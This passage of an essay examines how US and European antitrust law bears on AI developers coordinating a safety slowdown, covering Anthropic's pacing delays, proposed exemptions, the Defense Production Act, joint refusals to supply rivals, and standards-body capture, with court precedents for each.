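*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are evidence that Amodei is sincere, although 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delays to cost little, or the rise may have had other causes.

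Anthropic could still benefit, since a company might accept a small cost to obtain a rule that costs its rivals more. But the plan could be good for the public even if Anthropic gained from it. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine the law's thresholds, testing fees and choice of evaluators, but not to reject the law before seeing them.

A request for regulation deserves more suspicion when it comes with a request for an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both. The combination is worrying because companies that agree to supply less normally risk losing customers to new competitors, and regulation can remove that risk by keeping those competitors out.

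### Lawful ways to slow down together

Legislation is the safest route. Felstead points out that developers obeying a law that orders them to stop are not conspiring with each other. A law would also bind companies that would never sign an agreement.

Congress could instead exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But in September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. Trump has also rejected calls for regulation. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, though Trump could still veto a bill.

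The scope of an exemption matters as much as whether one is granted. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Developers could discuss how to test for dangerous behaviour without telling each other their prices or launch dates, but an agreement on when to release models would need much wider protection.

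The government can also supervise an agreement. The Defense Production Act can give companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that address a threat to national defence. Before such an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or with no agreement at all. This requirement resembles the necessity stage of the proportionality test. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify, especially if the administration thought a slowdown would harm national defence.

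Informal government approval doesn't protect companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that officials had known about and approved their plan. The US Supreme Court said this would not have given them immunity. Developers therefore can't rely on the White House accord to protect an agreement to slow down.

A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify, but developers that did so could not cite the letter as a defence either. The Indiana dentists had argued that their rule served state policy, but the Court held that private collusion is immune on that ground only if the state actively supervises it.

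Finally, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A favorable answer reduces their legal risk, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. In a comment, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research benefit competition. That presumption would help developers build a shared safety test, but it fits a pause poorly, because developers who pause are holding something back rather than trying to produce it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing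 routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Competition authorities have said little specifically about AI safety cooperation. Ferguson's remarks are the clearest public statement, but he was giving his personal opinion. As of early December, neither the American agencies nor the European Commission appears to have published formal guidance on a joint AI pause. Felstead suggests that new American guidelines should explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. The guidelines could also list information that developers may share safely, such as descriptions of incidents.

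### When developers refuse to supply a rival

A company can usually choose its own customers. Anthropic decided by itself to limit Fable 5's help with AI development, so the ban on agreements does not apply. Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation by a single company, but this would be hard to prove while OpenAI and Google sell similar models. European law places limits on dominant companies and prohibits some refusals to supply competitors.

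The legal position changes if developers act together. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to deny their best models to any developer with poor safeguards, they might keep dangerous abilities from careless companies, but they would also be boycotting competitors. They would struggle, as the engineers did, to defend the boycott on safety grounds.

Developers would face a similar risk if they jointly cut off companies they suspected of copying their models. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The US Supreme Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal. Each developer can still block suspected copiers on its own, and can report them to the authorities.

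Joint safety standards can also exclude rivals. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose rules could eventually determine which models may be sold. The developers paying for the body might prefer tests that their own models pass easily.

Steel companies did something similar in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association was about to vote on whether its electrical safety code should allow plastic pipes for wiring, which competed with steel ones. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Some people had genuine concerns that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, but the US Supreme Court refused to protect the campaign as ordinary lobbying. A standards body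 for AI could guard against companies packing a vote in this way by giving most of the votes to people who neither develop nor sell models.
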